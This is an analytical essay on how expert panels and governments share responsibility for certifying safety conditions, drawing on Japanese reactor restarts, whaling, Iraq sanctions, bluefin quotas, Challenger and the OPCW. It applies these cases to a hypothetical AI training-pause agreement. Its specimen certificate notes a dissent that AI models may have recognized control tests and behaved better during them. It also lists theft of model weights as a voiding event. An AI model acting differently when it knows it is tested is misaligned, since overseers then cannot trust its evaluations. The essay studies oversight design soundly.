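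Neither body then took responsibility for the remaining risk. Tanaka would vouch only for compliance with the standards, while ministers cited his agency's finding as their reason to go ahead. Suga did mention that restarting would reduce the almost 4 trillion yen a year Japan was spending abroad on fuel for other power stations, but he did not weigh this benefit against the danger of an accident. WISE International complained that "each body sidesteps their responsibility", and the lawyers' association JLAF, in *川内原発の再稼働に反対する声明*, saw a return to a system in which nobody is responsible. Both groups oppose restarts, but the public statements of Tanaka and the ministers support this complaint.

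The NRA has since defined its role more formally. Its secretariat, 原子力規制庁 (2023), quoted a July 2020 decision under which the NRA sets standards, checks whether plants meet them and carries out inspections. The decision treated how long Japan should use its reactors as a policy question on which the NRA should not give an opinion. It served to justify moving the 40-year limit on reactor operation from the reactor safety law to the electricity business law. The NRA still judges whether an aging reactor meets its technical standards. This division of roles is defensible, but it shows that a panel can give the government more freedom to act by defining its own role narrowly.

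### Local consent as the second key

No statute requires a governor or mayor to approve a restart. *川内原子力発電所 1、2 号機の適合性審査の進捗に際して* (服部 2014), by the president of the industry association, lists the legal steps that remained for Sendai, such as approval of the construction plan and an inspection before operation, and then adds the need to win local understanding. The national energy plan of April 2014 provided for restarting the reactors that the NRA found to meet its standards. On paper, a restart was almost automatic after that finding, except that the operator made the final decision.

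By custom, operators also waited for local consent before restarting, but custom did not settle the procedure or even who had to agree. On the day of the Sendai finding, Shimane, another prefecture with a nuclear plant, said in its *川内原子力発電所１、２号機の審査書案決定にあたっての知事コメント* (2014) that it was unclear how the national government would ask local authorities to agree to a restart. The city that hosts the Sendai plant supported the restart, while more than half of the residents of a neighboring city signed a petition against it. Sendai's first reactor restarted in August 2015.

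The custom mattered most at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata Prefecture, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also ran Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO applied for a review of reactors 6 and 7 in September 2013, and the NRA approved them on December 27, 2017. At that day's press conference, the NRA's chairman at the time, Toyoshi Fuketa, said there had been no clear guideline for judging whether the company responsible for the accident was fit to run another plant (原子力規制委員会, 2017). He thought the individual commissioners had probably struggled with the question. The NRA's approval therefore rested partly on a judgment made without clear criteria.

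The reactors then stayed shut for another eight years. TEPCO was responsible for part of that delay, because the NRA barred it from moving nuclear fuel at the plant from 2021 until the end of 2023 after security failures there. The 2017 approval remained valid during the ban, although the failures bore directly on the company's fitness to run the plant.

After the ban ended, the decision depended on Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi. In October 2025 the national government promised to cover the full cost of evacuation routes, and TEPCO offered the prefecture 100 billion yen (about $640 million) to encourage new businesses and jobs, according to the Nippon.com article *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*. In a survey the prefecture published that month, 60 percent of residents thought the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70 percent worried about TEPCO operating the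 plant, Dawn reported. Hanazumi announced his consent on November 21, and the prefectural assembly backed him a month later. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reported that Reactor 6 started up on January 21, 2026, for the first time in 13 years and 10 months. It has operated commercially since April.

Before consenting, Hanazumi sought assurances from the national government on seven points, listed in *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. They include evacuation roads, shelters, compensation, subsidies and whether TEPCO could be trusted. The conformity review had left out most of these matters, so a local politician was dealing with questions the regulator had not answered, as supporters of a separate political decision would hope.

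But the governor accepted promises, and the reactor started before the government had kept them. By September 2026, 88 places along the evacuation roads still needed work. Planners were surveying or designing 81 of them, builders were working on seven, and none was finished. The government had begun projects for 24 of about 50 planned shelters, and most of those projects were still being designed. About 416,000 people live within 30 kilometers of the plant. Condition 5 of the example agreement has the same weakness because it requires each state to file a plan for job losses but not to carry it out.

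In November 2026, TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor at the plant after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). Approving a design does not establish that builders have followed it, so Japan also requires an inspection before a reactor operates. An AI panel would need a similar check on whether a laboratory uses the safeguards the panel examined.

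### A specimen certificate

The certificate below applies these lessons to the example agreement. In this example, the panel issues the certificate in the fifth year of the pause, and a specialist may vote "met" on a condition only if they are at least 80 percent sure. All the entries are invented.

| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall finding | Eight of the fifteen specialists find all five conditions met. The panel issues the certificate. |
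| Condition 1: inspectors can locate chips and detect runs | Met, 14 votes to 1. Median confidence 97 percent. |
| Condition 2: control methods have worked for three years | Met, 9 votes to 6. Median confidence 85 percent. |
| Condition 3: testers fail to get help with an attack | Met, 11 votes to 4. Median confidence 90 percent. No success in 3,000 hours, which is compatible with up to one success per 1,000 hours. |
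| Condition 4: developers can protect model weights | Met, 12 votes to 3. Median confidence 95 percent. |
| Condition 5: every state has filed a plan | Met, 15 votes to 0. Median confidence 99 percent. The panel did not judge the quality of the plans. |
| All five conditions together | Median confidence 75 percent. |
| Main dissent | Six specialists reject the finding on condition 2 because the models may have recognized the tests and behaved better during them. |
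| Models and computing scale covered | Training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that use training methods known on the date of issue. |
| Expiry | Twelve months after the date of issue. |
| Events that void the certificate | Theft of a frontier model's weights. Loss of inspectors' access in any member state. Discovery of a secret run above the cap. Proof that a model recognized the tests. A new method that cuts the computation needed for a given capability by more than a factor of three. |
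| Questions without an accepted method | Whether control methods that worked below 10²⁴ FLOP will work at 10²⁵. How likely a catastrophe is if the cap rises. |
| What the panel does not claim | That training up to 10²⁵ FLOP is safe. That the benefits outweigh the risks. That states outside the agreement will hold back. How any state should vote. |

The entry for all five conditions together matters because separate findings can look more reassuring than they are. The panel's median confidence is at least 85 percent for every condition. But if the conditions are independent, the chance that all five are met is 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 70 percent. If they tend to hold or fail together, the chance is higher, but never above 85 percent, the figure for the weakest condition. The 80 percent standard applies to each condition separately, so the panel can certify even though its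 median confidence in all five is only 75 percent. Deciding how sure the specialists must be means deciding how much risk to accept, so the states should set the standard and decide whether it applies to each condition or to all five together.

The expiry date and the last voiding event both address algorithmic progress. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP will allow much more capable models a year after the panel signs, and a sudden threefold advance would have the same effect immediately. The dispute over Translarna showed why the agreement needs a default rule for the cap when an approval expires. That rule must also cover models already in training.

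The two entries at the bottom follow Weinberg's advice to mark where science ends. Condition 2 covers only whether control methods have worked on past models, which is a test question. Whether they will work on the next model is part of the risk question, and the specialists admit they have no accepted way to answer it. Governments have to decide without that answer, and they also have to judge matters the panel never examined, such as who will benefit and what outside states will do.

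Tanaka's experience suggests that a disclaimer is not enough, since he gave one in public and a minister still said reactors had been certified as safe. The states could make such claims harder by voting on a text that contains their own answer to the acceptability question. Besides raising the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP, they would acknowledge that the panel is 75 percent confident, that six specialists dissent on control methods and that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They would then give their reasons for accepting the risk. A government that voted for this text could not easily claim later that it had only followed the experts. Some governments might refuse to vote for it even if they wanted training to resume, which would add to the risk of wrongful delay.

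## What happens when the experts say yes and the states say no?

In the example agreement, any four governments can keep the training cap at 10²⁴ FLOP even after the panel certifies all five conditions. International bodies have refused in this way before. The International Whaling Commission still bans commercial whaling more than thirty years after its scientists finished a method for setting safe catches. The UN Security Council kept an embargo on Iraqi oil for years after nuclear inspectors had found no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb.

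Critics of such refusals see the condition as part of a bargain, in which a government accepts a restriction because it expects relief once the experts report that the condition is met. Refusing relief at that point, or adding a new condition, cheats that government. If this goes on, the governments that want relief stop cooperating or leave. Defenders reply that the experts answered only the question put to them. States may still object on ethical grounds, distrust whoever benefits or doubt that anyone will enforce the new limits, and findings about whale numbers or centrifuges don't settle those objections.

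### A moratorium with a review date

The IWC consists of the governments that signed a 1946 whaling treaty. Its binding rules, including catch limits, are in an annex to the treaty called the Schedule, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast for or against to change. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting in the 1985–86 season. The amendment committed them to review the zero limits based on the best scientific advice, assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990, and then consider other limits.

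The moratorium had a review date but no end date. The whaling states had needed just over a quarter of the votes to block it and got 22 percent. They would need three-quarters to end it.

The Scientific Committee, a body of about 100 specialists, had not advised that conservation required a ban on every stock, so the governments went further than their scientists in adopting the moratorium as well as in keeping it. But according to an account on a United Nations website, the moratorium's wording implies that better science might allow limits above zero for some stocks, and the committee spent more than eight years working out how to set them.

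### What the whaling algorithm computes

The result was the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales of a given stock people may kill each year. Its core, the Catch Limit Algorithm, needs only two kinds of data: the record of past catches, and survey estimates of how many whales are alive now, with their margins of error. From these it derives a range of plausible values for D, the present stock as a share of the stock before hunting began, and for μ, a measure of how fast the stock can grow. For each plausible combination, with P whales alive now, the limit is

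L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D is above 0.54, and zero otherwise.

The algorithm then takes a value somewhat below the middle of these results, so a stock that scientists know little about generally gets a lower limit. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reported the same 54 percent threshold in 1993 and said the limits would let stocks grow to more than 70 percent of their original size.

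For simplicity, this example uses a single set of values. If there were 100,000 whales before hunting and there are 80,000 now, D is 0.8. With μ at 2 percent, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.26 × 80,000, or about 1,250 whales a year. But if whalers concealed many of their catches and the original stock was really 150,000, the same 80,000 whales are only 53 percent of it, and the limit falls to zero.

IWC members had reason to worry about this, since they had recently learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. Inspectors aboard whaling ships would enforce the limits and also check the catch figures, because the algorithm produces safe limits only if catches are reported honestly.

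### The refusal at Kyoto

The IWC's members accepted a draft of the procedure in 1992 and noted further steps they had to complete before it could be used. At their 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the finished version, but the members declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, the British whale expert Philip Hammond, resigned. In a letter to the IWC's secretary, quoted in The Independent, he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if its unanimous recommendations on a matter of primary importance "are treated with contempt".

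Hammond objected that the members had refused even the scientific step, as if the states in the example agreement had refused to receive the certificate. He was not asking for whaling to start, and he stressed that adopting the procedure would not commit anyone to ending the moratorium. Before doing so, the members would still have to debate humane killing and international observers.

In a letter that The Independent printed as *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader asked whether Hammond expected a minority of nations intent on whaling to dominate the IWC. The reader also objected that nobody outside the committee had yet established what its computer simulations appeared to show. This second objection was much weaker within a year, after the committee had dealt with the concerns raised in a review by the US National Marine Fisheries Service. The point about majorities is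 harder to answer. The treaty requires that changes to the Schedule "shall be based on scientific findings" (quoted in Donovan and Hammond, *Scientific Committee Handbook*), but this requirement doesn't apply when governments leave the limits at zero, because they are not changing anything.

### The inspection scheme that never came

In 1994 the members accepted the procedure after all. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) treats it as the main scientific part of a larger scheme and lists what was still missing:

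- an inspection and observation scheme that would deal with false catch reports
- fuller guidelines for international surveys
- arrangements to keep total catches within the limits
- the entry of all this into the Schedule, which takes three-quarters of the votes

Until then nobody was to use the procedure, and the moratorium stayed in place. The animal-protection newspaper Animal People nevertheless estimated in *Whales for missiles* (1994) that the IWC was perhaps less than a year from ending the moratorium.

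A year later the British government told Parliament that the members had made little progress on the scheme, according to Hansard (1995), the official record. In 1998 the International Whaling Commission agreed that the limits must cover every whale that people kill, including those that die in fishing nets or collisions with ships. The Commission was still waiting for an inspection and observer system (International Whaling Commission, 1999), and it considered a draft text from Japan (International Whaling Commission, 2000). The members have never agreed on the scheme, and a compromise proposal circulated by the International Whaling Commission (2010) named catch limits and international trade as the two issues on which consensus had proved especially difficult.

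Critics say the majority kept changing the conditions, but the dates only partly support them. The 1982 amendment did not mention inspection, but members were discussing further steps in 1992, before the unanimous recommendation, and Hammond himself expected a debate about observers. The 1998 rule on nets and ships came later, but it fills in an item on the 1994 list, and it makes sense because the algorithm has to count all the deaths that people cause.

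The critics have better evidence in some governments' opposition to whaling itself. The UK Government opposes all whaling except limited aboriginal subsistence whaling (hunts by indigenous communities for their own needs), according to its *The International Whaling Commission*. A government with that policy had little reason to help finish a scheme that would allow commercial whaling, however good the inspectors were. The International Whaling Commission has accepted calculated catch limits when its members did not object to the purpose of the hunt. Its 2018 *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, for example, extended the quotas for aboriginal whaling under rules that draw on a similar algorithm. The obstacle to commercial catches was therefore probably not distrust of the mathematics.

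### Objecting, leaving and coming back

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1993) describes how a government can avoid being bound by a change to the Schedule if it objects within 90 days. Norway objected to the moratorium in 1982 and never withdrew the objection, so it could resume commercial whaling in 1993 without leaving the IWC. That year it allowed its whalers to catch 296 minke whales, 160 for sale and 136 for research. Norway had announced its plans in 1992, so the refusal at Kyoto did not cause them, but it gave Norway no reason to change them.

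Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and came back ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure and stayed bound by the moratorium. In 2018 it proposed to set catch limits for abundant stocks and to make future changes easier to adopt. The proposal failed, with 27 votes for, 41 against and two abstentions. It needed 51 of the 68 votes cast, and it would have failed under a simple majority too. Japan left the IWC on June 30, 2019, and its whalers resumed commercial hunting the next day.

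So refusal did drive Japan out, but only 26 years after Kyoto. Japan could wait that long because the treaty lets governments license whaling for research, and it sold the meat. The departure also did less damage than one might expect, since Japan gave up its Antarctic hunt and now whales only in its own waters. Japan's Fisheries Agency still publishes catch limits calculated in line with the scientists' method, the Revised Management Procedure. But Japan now chooses the settings, and it has chosen one that aims for stocks at about 60 percent of their original size instead of more than 70.

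### How one veto kept an embargo in force

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Once the war was over, the Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers and any means of making nuclear weapons, and to accept monitoring afterward. A UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the chemical, biological and missile parts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear part.

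The resolution set different tests for the two halves of the embargo. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund for the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps. The Council was to review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices". A government that objected to how Saddam Hussein treated his own people therefore had a basis in the text for keeping the ban on sales to Iraq, but not the ban on purchases from it.

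The oil embargo, however, could end only if the Council agreed. A Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from a permanent member (the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China). The United States could therefore keep the embargo in place alone, even if the other fourteen members thought that Iraq had disarmed, although it had needed other countries' votes to impose the embargo in 1990.

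MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, called this a "reverse veto" and argued that ambiguous conditions made it easier to use. A permanent member did not have to cast its veto to block a change. Jeremy Greenstock, then Britain's ambassador to the UN, recalls in *Developments at the UN* that in 2001 the United States would have resisted any attempt to drop the sanctions, with a veto if necessary, so nobody had much to gain from trying. Under the EU's "no opinion" rule for medicines, the decision would have passed to the Commission after such a deadlock, but the Security Council has no executive to take over.

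### The dispute over closing the nuclear file

In October 1997 the IAEA reported that it had removed all of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material and found no indication that Iraq could still produce a significant amount. It said its investigation had reached "a point of diminishing returns", a phrase that Britain's Iraq Inquiry quoted in its 2016 report. The IAEA would not declare the case closed, because no inspection of a whole country can prove that nothing is hidden. It added that deciding how much of this uncertainty to accept was a policy judgment.

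In November, the head of the IAEA's inspection team repeated to the Council that the IAEA was responsible for submitting facts and the Council for deciding whether to interpret them favorably, according to the briefing notes forwarded in *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1997). This is the division between the risk question and the acceptability question.

The team leader also went through five unresolved matters of differing importance. He thought the missing description of Iraq's postwar purchasing system was of no major significance. It was more troubling that Iraq had mentioned a government committee for limiting the damage from its treaty violation and then denied that the committee had ever existed. The IAEA suspected that such a committee might still be directing the concealment. Iraq had also destroyed a file on foreign offers of help, and it had hidden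 documents and equipment at a farm until August 1995. Finally, Iraq put off writing a summary of what its nuclear scientists had achieved, fearing that it would provoke further questions and delay a decision. It offered to write the summary after "the nuclear file is closed".

Iraq delivered the summary in early 1998, and the IAEA found the final version consistent with its own picture of the program. By April the agency had made almost 1,250 monitoring inspections without detecting anything prohibited. It was still waiting for Iraq to pass penal laws against banned activities and to say whether any document recorded the government's decision to abandon the program, though Iraq could not produce such a document if none had been written.

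The Council then had to decide whether to move the nuclear file from investigation to monitoring. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, suggested that the matter might be closed at a later date, Inter Press Service reported. On May 14 the Council adopted a statement drafted by the United States and Russia, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The United Nations' *Presidential Statement Calls For Continued Implementation of 23 February Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) records that the Council would make the move once the IAEA reported that Iraq had responded to all of the agency's questions and concerns. The IAEA had left the Council to judge the remaining uncertainty, but the Council instead asked the IAEA for a report that left none.

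At the end of July the IAEA reported no progress on documents that would prove the program had ended. On August 5 Iraq announced that it would suspend cooperation. It would no longer help inspectors investigate the old program, and it would admit them only to sites it routinely declared. Later that month the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998) concluded that the open questions did not prevent full monitoring, which already assumed that Iraq had kept its expertise. Iraq's new restrictions, however, did prevent it. Greenstock recalls that the Council came close that summer to agreeing that Iraq was no longer pursuing nuclear weapons, but that the United States blocked this because Iraq had not met every detailed requirement.

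This certificate covered only some of the conditions. Closing the nuclear file would not have ended the restrictions on Iraqi oil, because the Council also had to be satisfied about chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and experts never certified those. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* reports that UNSCOM thought it "highly likely" that it would discover prohibited items if it had full access. In the example agreement, the comparable case is a panel that finds one condition met but refuses the certificate.

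Iraq complained of "deliberate prolongation" in a letter now in the United Nations archives. Its best evidence was a March 1997 speech by the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright. She rejected the view that the Security Council should lift sanctions if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and wanted Iraq to prove its peaceful intentions too. The preamble of Resolution 687 mentions those intentions, but the clause on oil does not. Iraqi officials who believed Albright had little reason to keep answering inspectors' questions.

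But Iraq's deceptions began long before anyone refused it anything, starting with its denial that the nuclear program existed. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, described a policy of misleading inspectors from the outset, which had cost Iraq more than $100 billion in oil revenue by 1997. Governments could reasonably ask what Iraq was protecting by giving up so much money.

The inspectors were right on the nuclear question. Dawn reported in October 2003, after the American-led invasion, that the IAEA had still found no evidence of an Iraqi nuclear program. The Butler Report, a British review of the intelligence on Iraq, called the inspectors' work effective but "not demonstrably complete", as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. In hindsight, the refusal to close the file was a wrongful delay, though nobody on the Council could have been sure of that in 1998.

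### The test of 1999

UNSCOM reported in December 1998 that it could no longer do its disarmament work in Iraq. Its inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. A year later, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with a new inspection body, UNMOVIC. Under the resolution, once the inspectors reported that Iraq had cooperated fully for 120 days, the Council would suspend the sanctions for 120 days and could then renew the suspension (United Nations, 1999).

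Iraq no longer had to finish disarming before it got any relief, but the relief was less secure. Resolution 687 had promised to end the oil ban for good, whereas the new relief would lapse every 120 days unless the Council voted to continue it. This meant that about three times a year, a single permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the renewal. A rule like this, which restores a lifted restriction unless there is agreement to keep it lifted, is called a snapback. The terms were also vague. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out that the Council had left "cooperated in all respects" and "key remaining disarmament tasks" for later discussion.

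Eleven members voted for the resolution, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Greenstock thought the abstentions gave it less political force. Iraq refused to let the inspectors in until late 2002. Meanwhile, oil left the country through Syria, Turkey and Jordan, and the sanctions gradually weakened without a decision to lift them. The Council ended most of them in May 2003, after the invasion.

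### Did the refusals break a bargain?

Both texts committed members to less than the frustrated governments wanted. IWC members undertook to consider other limits, and Council members undertook to end the oil ban if they agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so no member was obliged to vote yes. But a promise to consider implies that the answer is still open, and for some governments it was not. Whatever the experts found, Britain would have opposed commercial whaling, and Albright would have kept sanctions on a disarmed Iraq. The charge of bad faith is strongest here, and it rests more on what governments had already decided than on how many conditions they added.

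The defenders are right that the experts had not answered every question. The whaling scientists had no special authority on whether killing whales for profit is acceptable, and the IAEA expressly left it to the Council to decide how much doubt was tolerable. The false Soviet catch reports and the hidden farm also gave grounds for distrust in the two cases.

The defense does not excuse refusing for one reason while asking for something else. In both disputes, the governments blocking a change let most of the argument focus on technical requirements, such as observers or missing documents. Whaling states could have spent years on a better inspection scheme without winning a vote from any government that opposed whaling on principle. When the stated objection is not the real one, meeting it accomplishes nothing, and the other side eventually notices.

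### The same refusal in the example agreement

If the panel issues the specimen certificate, but eight states vote to raise the cap and four vote no, the cap stays where it is. Raising it takes nine of the twelve votes, the same three-quarters majority that the IWC requires.

If the critics are right, the four will ask for more evidence on condition 2, where six of the fifteen specialists dissented. The panel cannot say whether control methods will work on stronger models, so the four could keep asking questions until the certificate expires after a year and the panel must start again. Some of its members might resign, as Hammond did. Developers who had been paying for tests and opening their laboratories to inspectors in the hope of resuming training would have less reason to continue, and a state with a frontier laboratory might leave.

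If the defenders are right, the four will have reasons that the other eight can address. A government that fears unemployment might accept a fund for displaced workers, and one that expects the benefits to go to two or three rich members might accept guaranteed access to the new models. One of the four would have to change its mind for the vote to pass. But if the four reject stronger AI on principle, as Britain rejects commercial whaling, no offer will change their votes, and the cap will stay where it is. It would help to know in advance how each government would vote if all fifteen specialists were certain.

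Both cases are poor guides to how long a frustrated state would wait. Japan stayed bound for three decades, partly because research whaling let it keep catching whales. Generous exemptions from the cap might also persuade an impatient government to stay. Better algorithms would gradually weaken the effect of the refusal, since within about two years developers under the old cap could match the models that the four states had voted to prevent. The eight would therefore have less reason to leave in the meantime.

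Much would depend on which states lost the vote. Iraq had no vote in the Council and could not leave the embargo, so all it could withdraw was its cooperation with inspectors. The states in a pause agreement vote, undergo inspection and can leave. If the eight in favor included the United States and China, those two could resume training together the day after they left, and the remaining members could do little about it. If the two were among the four opposed, the states that lost would have few chips to train on and probably nowhere better to go. If either country could block an increase alone, as in the MIRI draft, the loser would be the other great power, which would also be in a different position from Iraq.

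## What happens when the experts say no and the states want to go ahead?

Suppose the panel in the example agreement refuses the certificate, and ten of the twelve governments still want to raise the training cap to 10²⁵ FLOP. The agreement keeps the cap at 10²⁴, but the ten governments can override the panel's finding, press its members to change it, or replace them with more agreeable ones. Rules that block one of these routes tend to make the others more attractive.

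### Overriding: the bluefin quota for 2009

The 48 governments in the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) decide how much bluefin tuna fishing boats may catch each year, with advice from the commission's scientists. In 2008 the scientists put the maximum catch from the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean stock at between 8,500 and 15,000 tonnes, according to the draft *Thunnus thynnus Appendix I listing proposal* (2009), which sought a ban on international trade in the fish. That November the governments set a quota of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, nearly 50% above the top of the scientists' range.

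EUbusiness presented the decision as a substantial reduction from the 2008 quota of 28,500 tonnes. IUCN, the international conservation union, blamed short-term economics and lobbying, and said ICCAT had again ignored its own scientists. Both descriptions were accurate, because the governments compared the new quota with the old one and the conservationists compared it with what the stock could sustain. Ten governments that raised a training cap to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP against the panel's finding could similarly present that as restraint, because it is less than a third of the 10²⁵ they had asked for.

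*Council Regulation (EC) No 302/2009* (2009) made ICCAT's new recovery plan part of EU law the following April, but the scientists' range had no such legal force. It was also unclear whether boats kept to the quota. The draft proposal casts doubt on a documentation scheme introduced in 2008 because the scheme had recorded only 2,781 tonnes, less than a tenth of that year's quota.

ICCAT corrected itself a year later by cutting its planned 2010 quota from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. Its chairman, Fabio Hazin, called the result "in full conformity with the scientific advice" (INFOSAMAK 2009). The new quota was within the scientists' range from the year before, though near the top. Environmental groups wanted a quota of zero. The campaign for a trade ban had probably helped, because a ban would have cut Mediterranean fishing fleets off from Japan, their main market. The governments had reason to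 fear that another treaty body would take the decision away from them.

The ban failed in March 2010, but ICCAT lowered the quota again, to 12,900 tonnes for 2011. The stock then recovered quickly, helped by the lower quotas, stricter inspection and some good years for young fish. By 2020 the quota had reached 36,000 tonnes, and in 2021 IUCN moved the Atlantic bluefin from "endangered" to "least concern". Overriding the scientists did limited damage because the governments could change course after one season and the remaining fish went on breeding. Lowering a training cap again would not remove the models that developers had copied in the meantime.

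### Pressing: the night before the *Challenger* launch

ICCAT's governments could openly ignore their scientists because the advice did not bind them. In January 1986, NASA officials were unwilling to launch a space shuttle against the advice of Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, so they needed the company to change its advice in order to launch on time.

Before each flight, Thiokol had to certify in writing that its boosters were ready, and NASA officials at three higher levels reviewed the certificate. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, none of this paperwork for *Challenger* mentioned the rubber seals in the booster joints, which hot gas had damaged on earlier flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had formally restricted launches because of the problem and then waived the restriction six times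 in a row.

On the evening of January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight the most soot had leaked past the first seal. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said that sealing a joint with cold rubber was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a telephone conference, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that such a limit might delay the launch until April.

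Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Around ten engineers were present, and by Boisjoly's account none of them spoke in favor of launching. After he and a colleague argued their case again, a senior vice president, Jerry Mason, said it had become a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch. A NASA official asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

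Lund's testimony explains how Thiokol's answer could change within half an hour without a new test. Thiokol normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove that because they had too little data on how the seals behaved in such cold.

Changing the question put to the specialists could turn a refusal into a certificate. In the specimen certificate, a specialist may vote "met" on a condition only if they are at least 80 percent sure. Suppose four specialists are 90 percent sure that the control methods have worked, eight are 50 percent sure and three are 10 percent sure. Only four vote "met", so the condition fails. If a chairman instead asks who is at least 80 percent sure that the methods have *not* worked, only three are, and the other twelve let the condition pass, even though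 nobody's view of the evidence has changed.

Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The evidence that cold weakened the seals was also less clear than it looks in hindsight, since soot had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. The Commission still concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "at the urging of Marshall", NASA's rocket center, to accommodate a major customer. A company that depends on a customer's contracts may know which answer the customer wants without being told.

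The launch director and the two most senior program managers, who made the final decision, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director was sure he would not have launched if he had known. The director of the Marshall center heard at five in the morning that there had been a concern and that his staff had settled it. NASA had several levels of approval above the engineers, but only the revised recommendation reached the top.

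### Replacing: the removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its members' stocks and factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, began a four-year term in May 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation to a second term, which would have lasted until May 2005.

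In February 2002 the United States asked José Bustani, director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to resign, accusing him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. He refused. In March the United States brought a motion of no confidence in him before the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, which removed him on April 22 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

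The two votes came out differently because the two bodies count abstentions differently. The Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, so the 18 abstentions had the same effect as votes against. The full conference needs two-thirds of the members that vote yes or no, so 48 of 55 was easily enough, even though fewer than half of the states taking part voted for removal. The Council's vote of 17 to 5 would also have passed under the conference's rule.

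Bustani has said that Washington wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there a year before the American-led invasion. Whether or not that is right, he had not refused to certify anything, so his removal is a precedent for how states could remove an expert who says no, more than for their doing it because of the refusal.

He took the OPCW to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003) rejected the OPCW's argument that a political decision by its highest body was beyond review. The tribunal held that dismissing an official before the end of a fixed term is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political. It called the stated reason, a lack of confidence in him, extremely vague.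 A fixed term protects the independence of an organization's head only if the body that makes the appointment cannot end it at will. Grave misconduct might justify early removal, but only after a proper hearing before an independent and impartial body.

The tribunal ruled fifteen months after Bustani's removal, when his successor had long been in office. He had not asked for his post back. It awarded him his salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. These sums are modest for a government that wants a different expert, and the whole organization pays them. On a panel of AI specialists, a member facing removal would need to have a hearing first, and to keep the seat and the vote until a tribunal has ruled.

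### Who can appoint and remove the panel

The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, has fifteen judges, the same number as there are specialists on the example agreement's panel. The court's rules make its judges hard to replace.

| Office | Term | Early removal |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Director-General | Four years, renewable once | No rule in the convention. In 2002 the member states voted, unlawfully according to the ILO tribunal. |
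| Director-General in the MIRI draft | Four years, renewable once | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Judge of the International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable, with five seats up for election every three years | Only if all the other judges agree that the judge no longer meets the conditions of office |

Staggered terms matter most when governments are in a hurry. Suppose three of the fifteen specialists think the conditions for resumption are met, and the governments fill every vacancy with someone who agrees with them. If all the terms end together, the panel can issue a certificate at its next meeting. If only five terms end, and one of the three supporters leaves, the panel will have seven supporters, one short of the eight needed, and the governments will have to wait another three years. By then some governments may have new leaders or new evidence.

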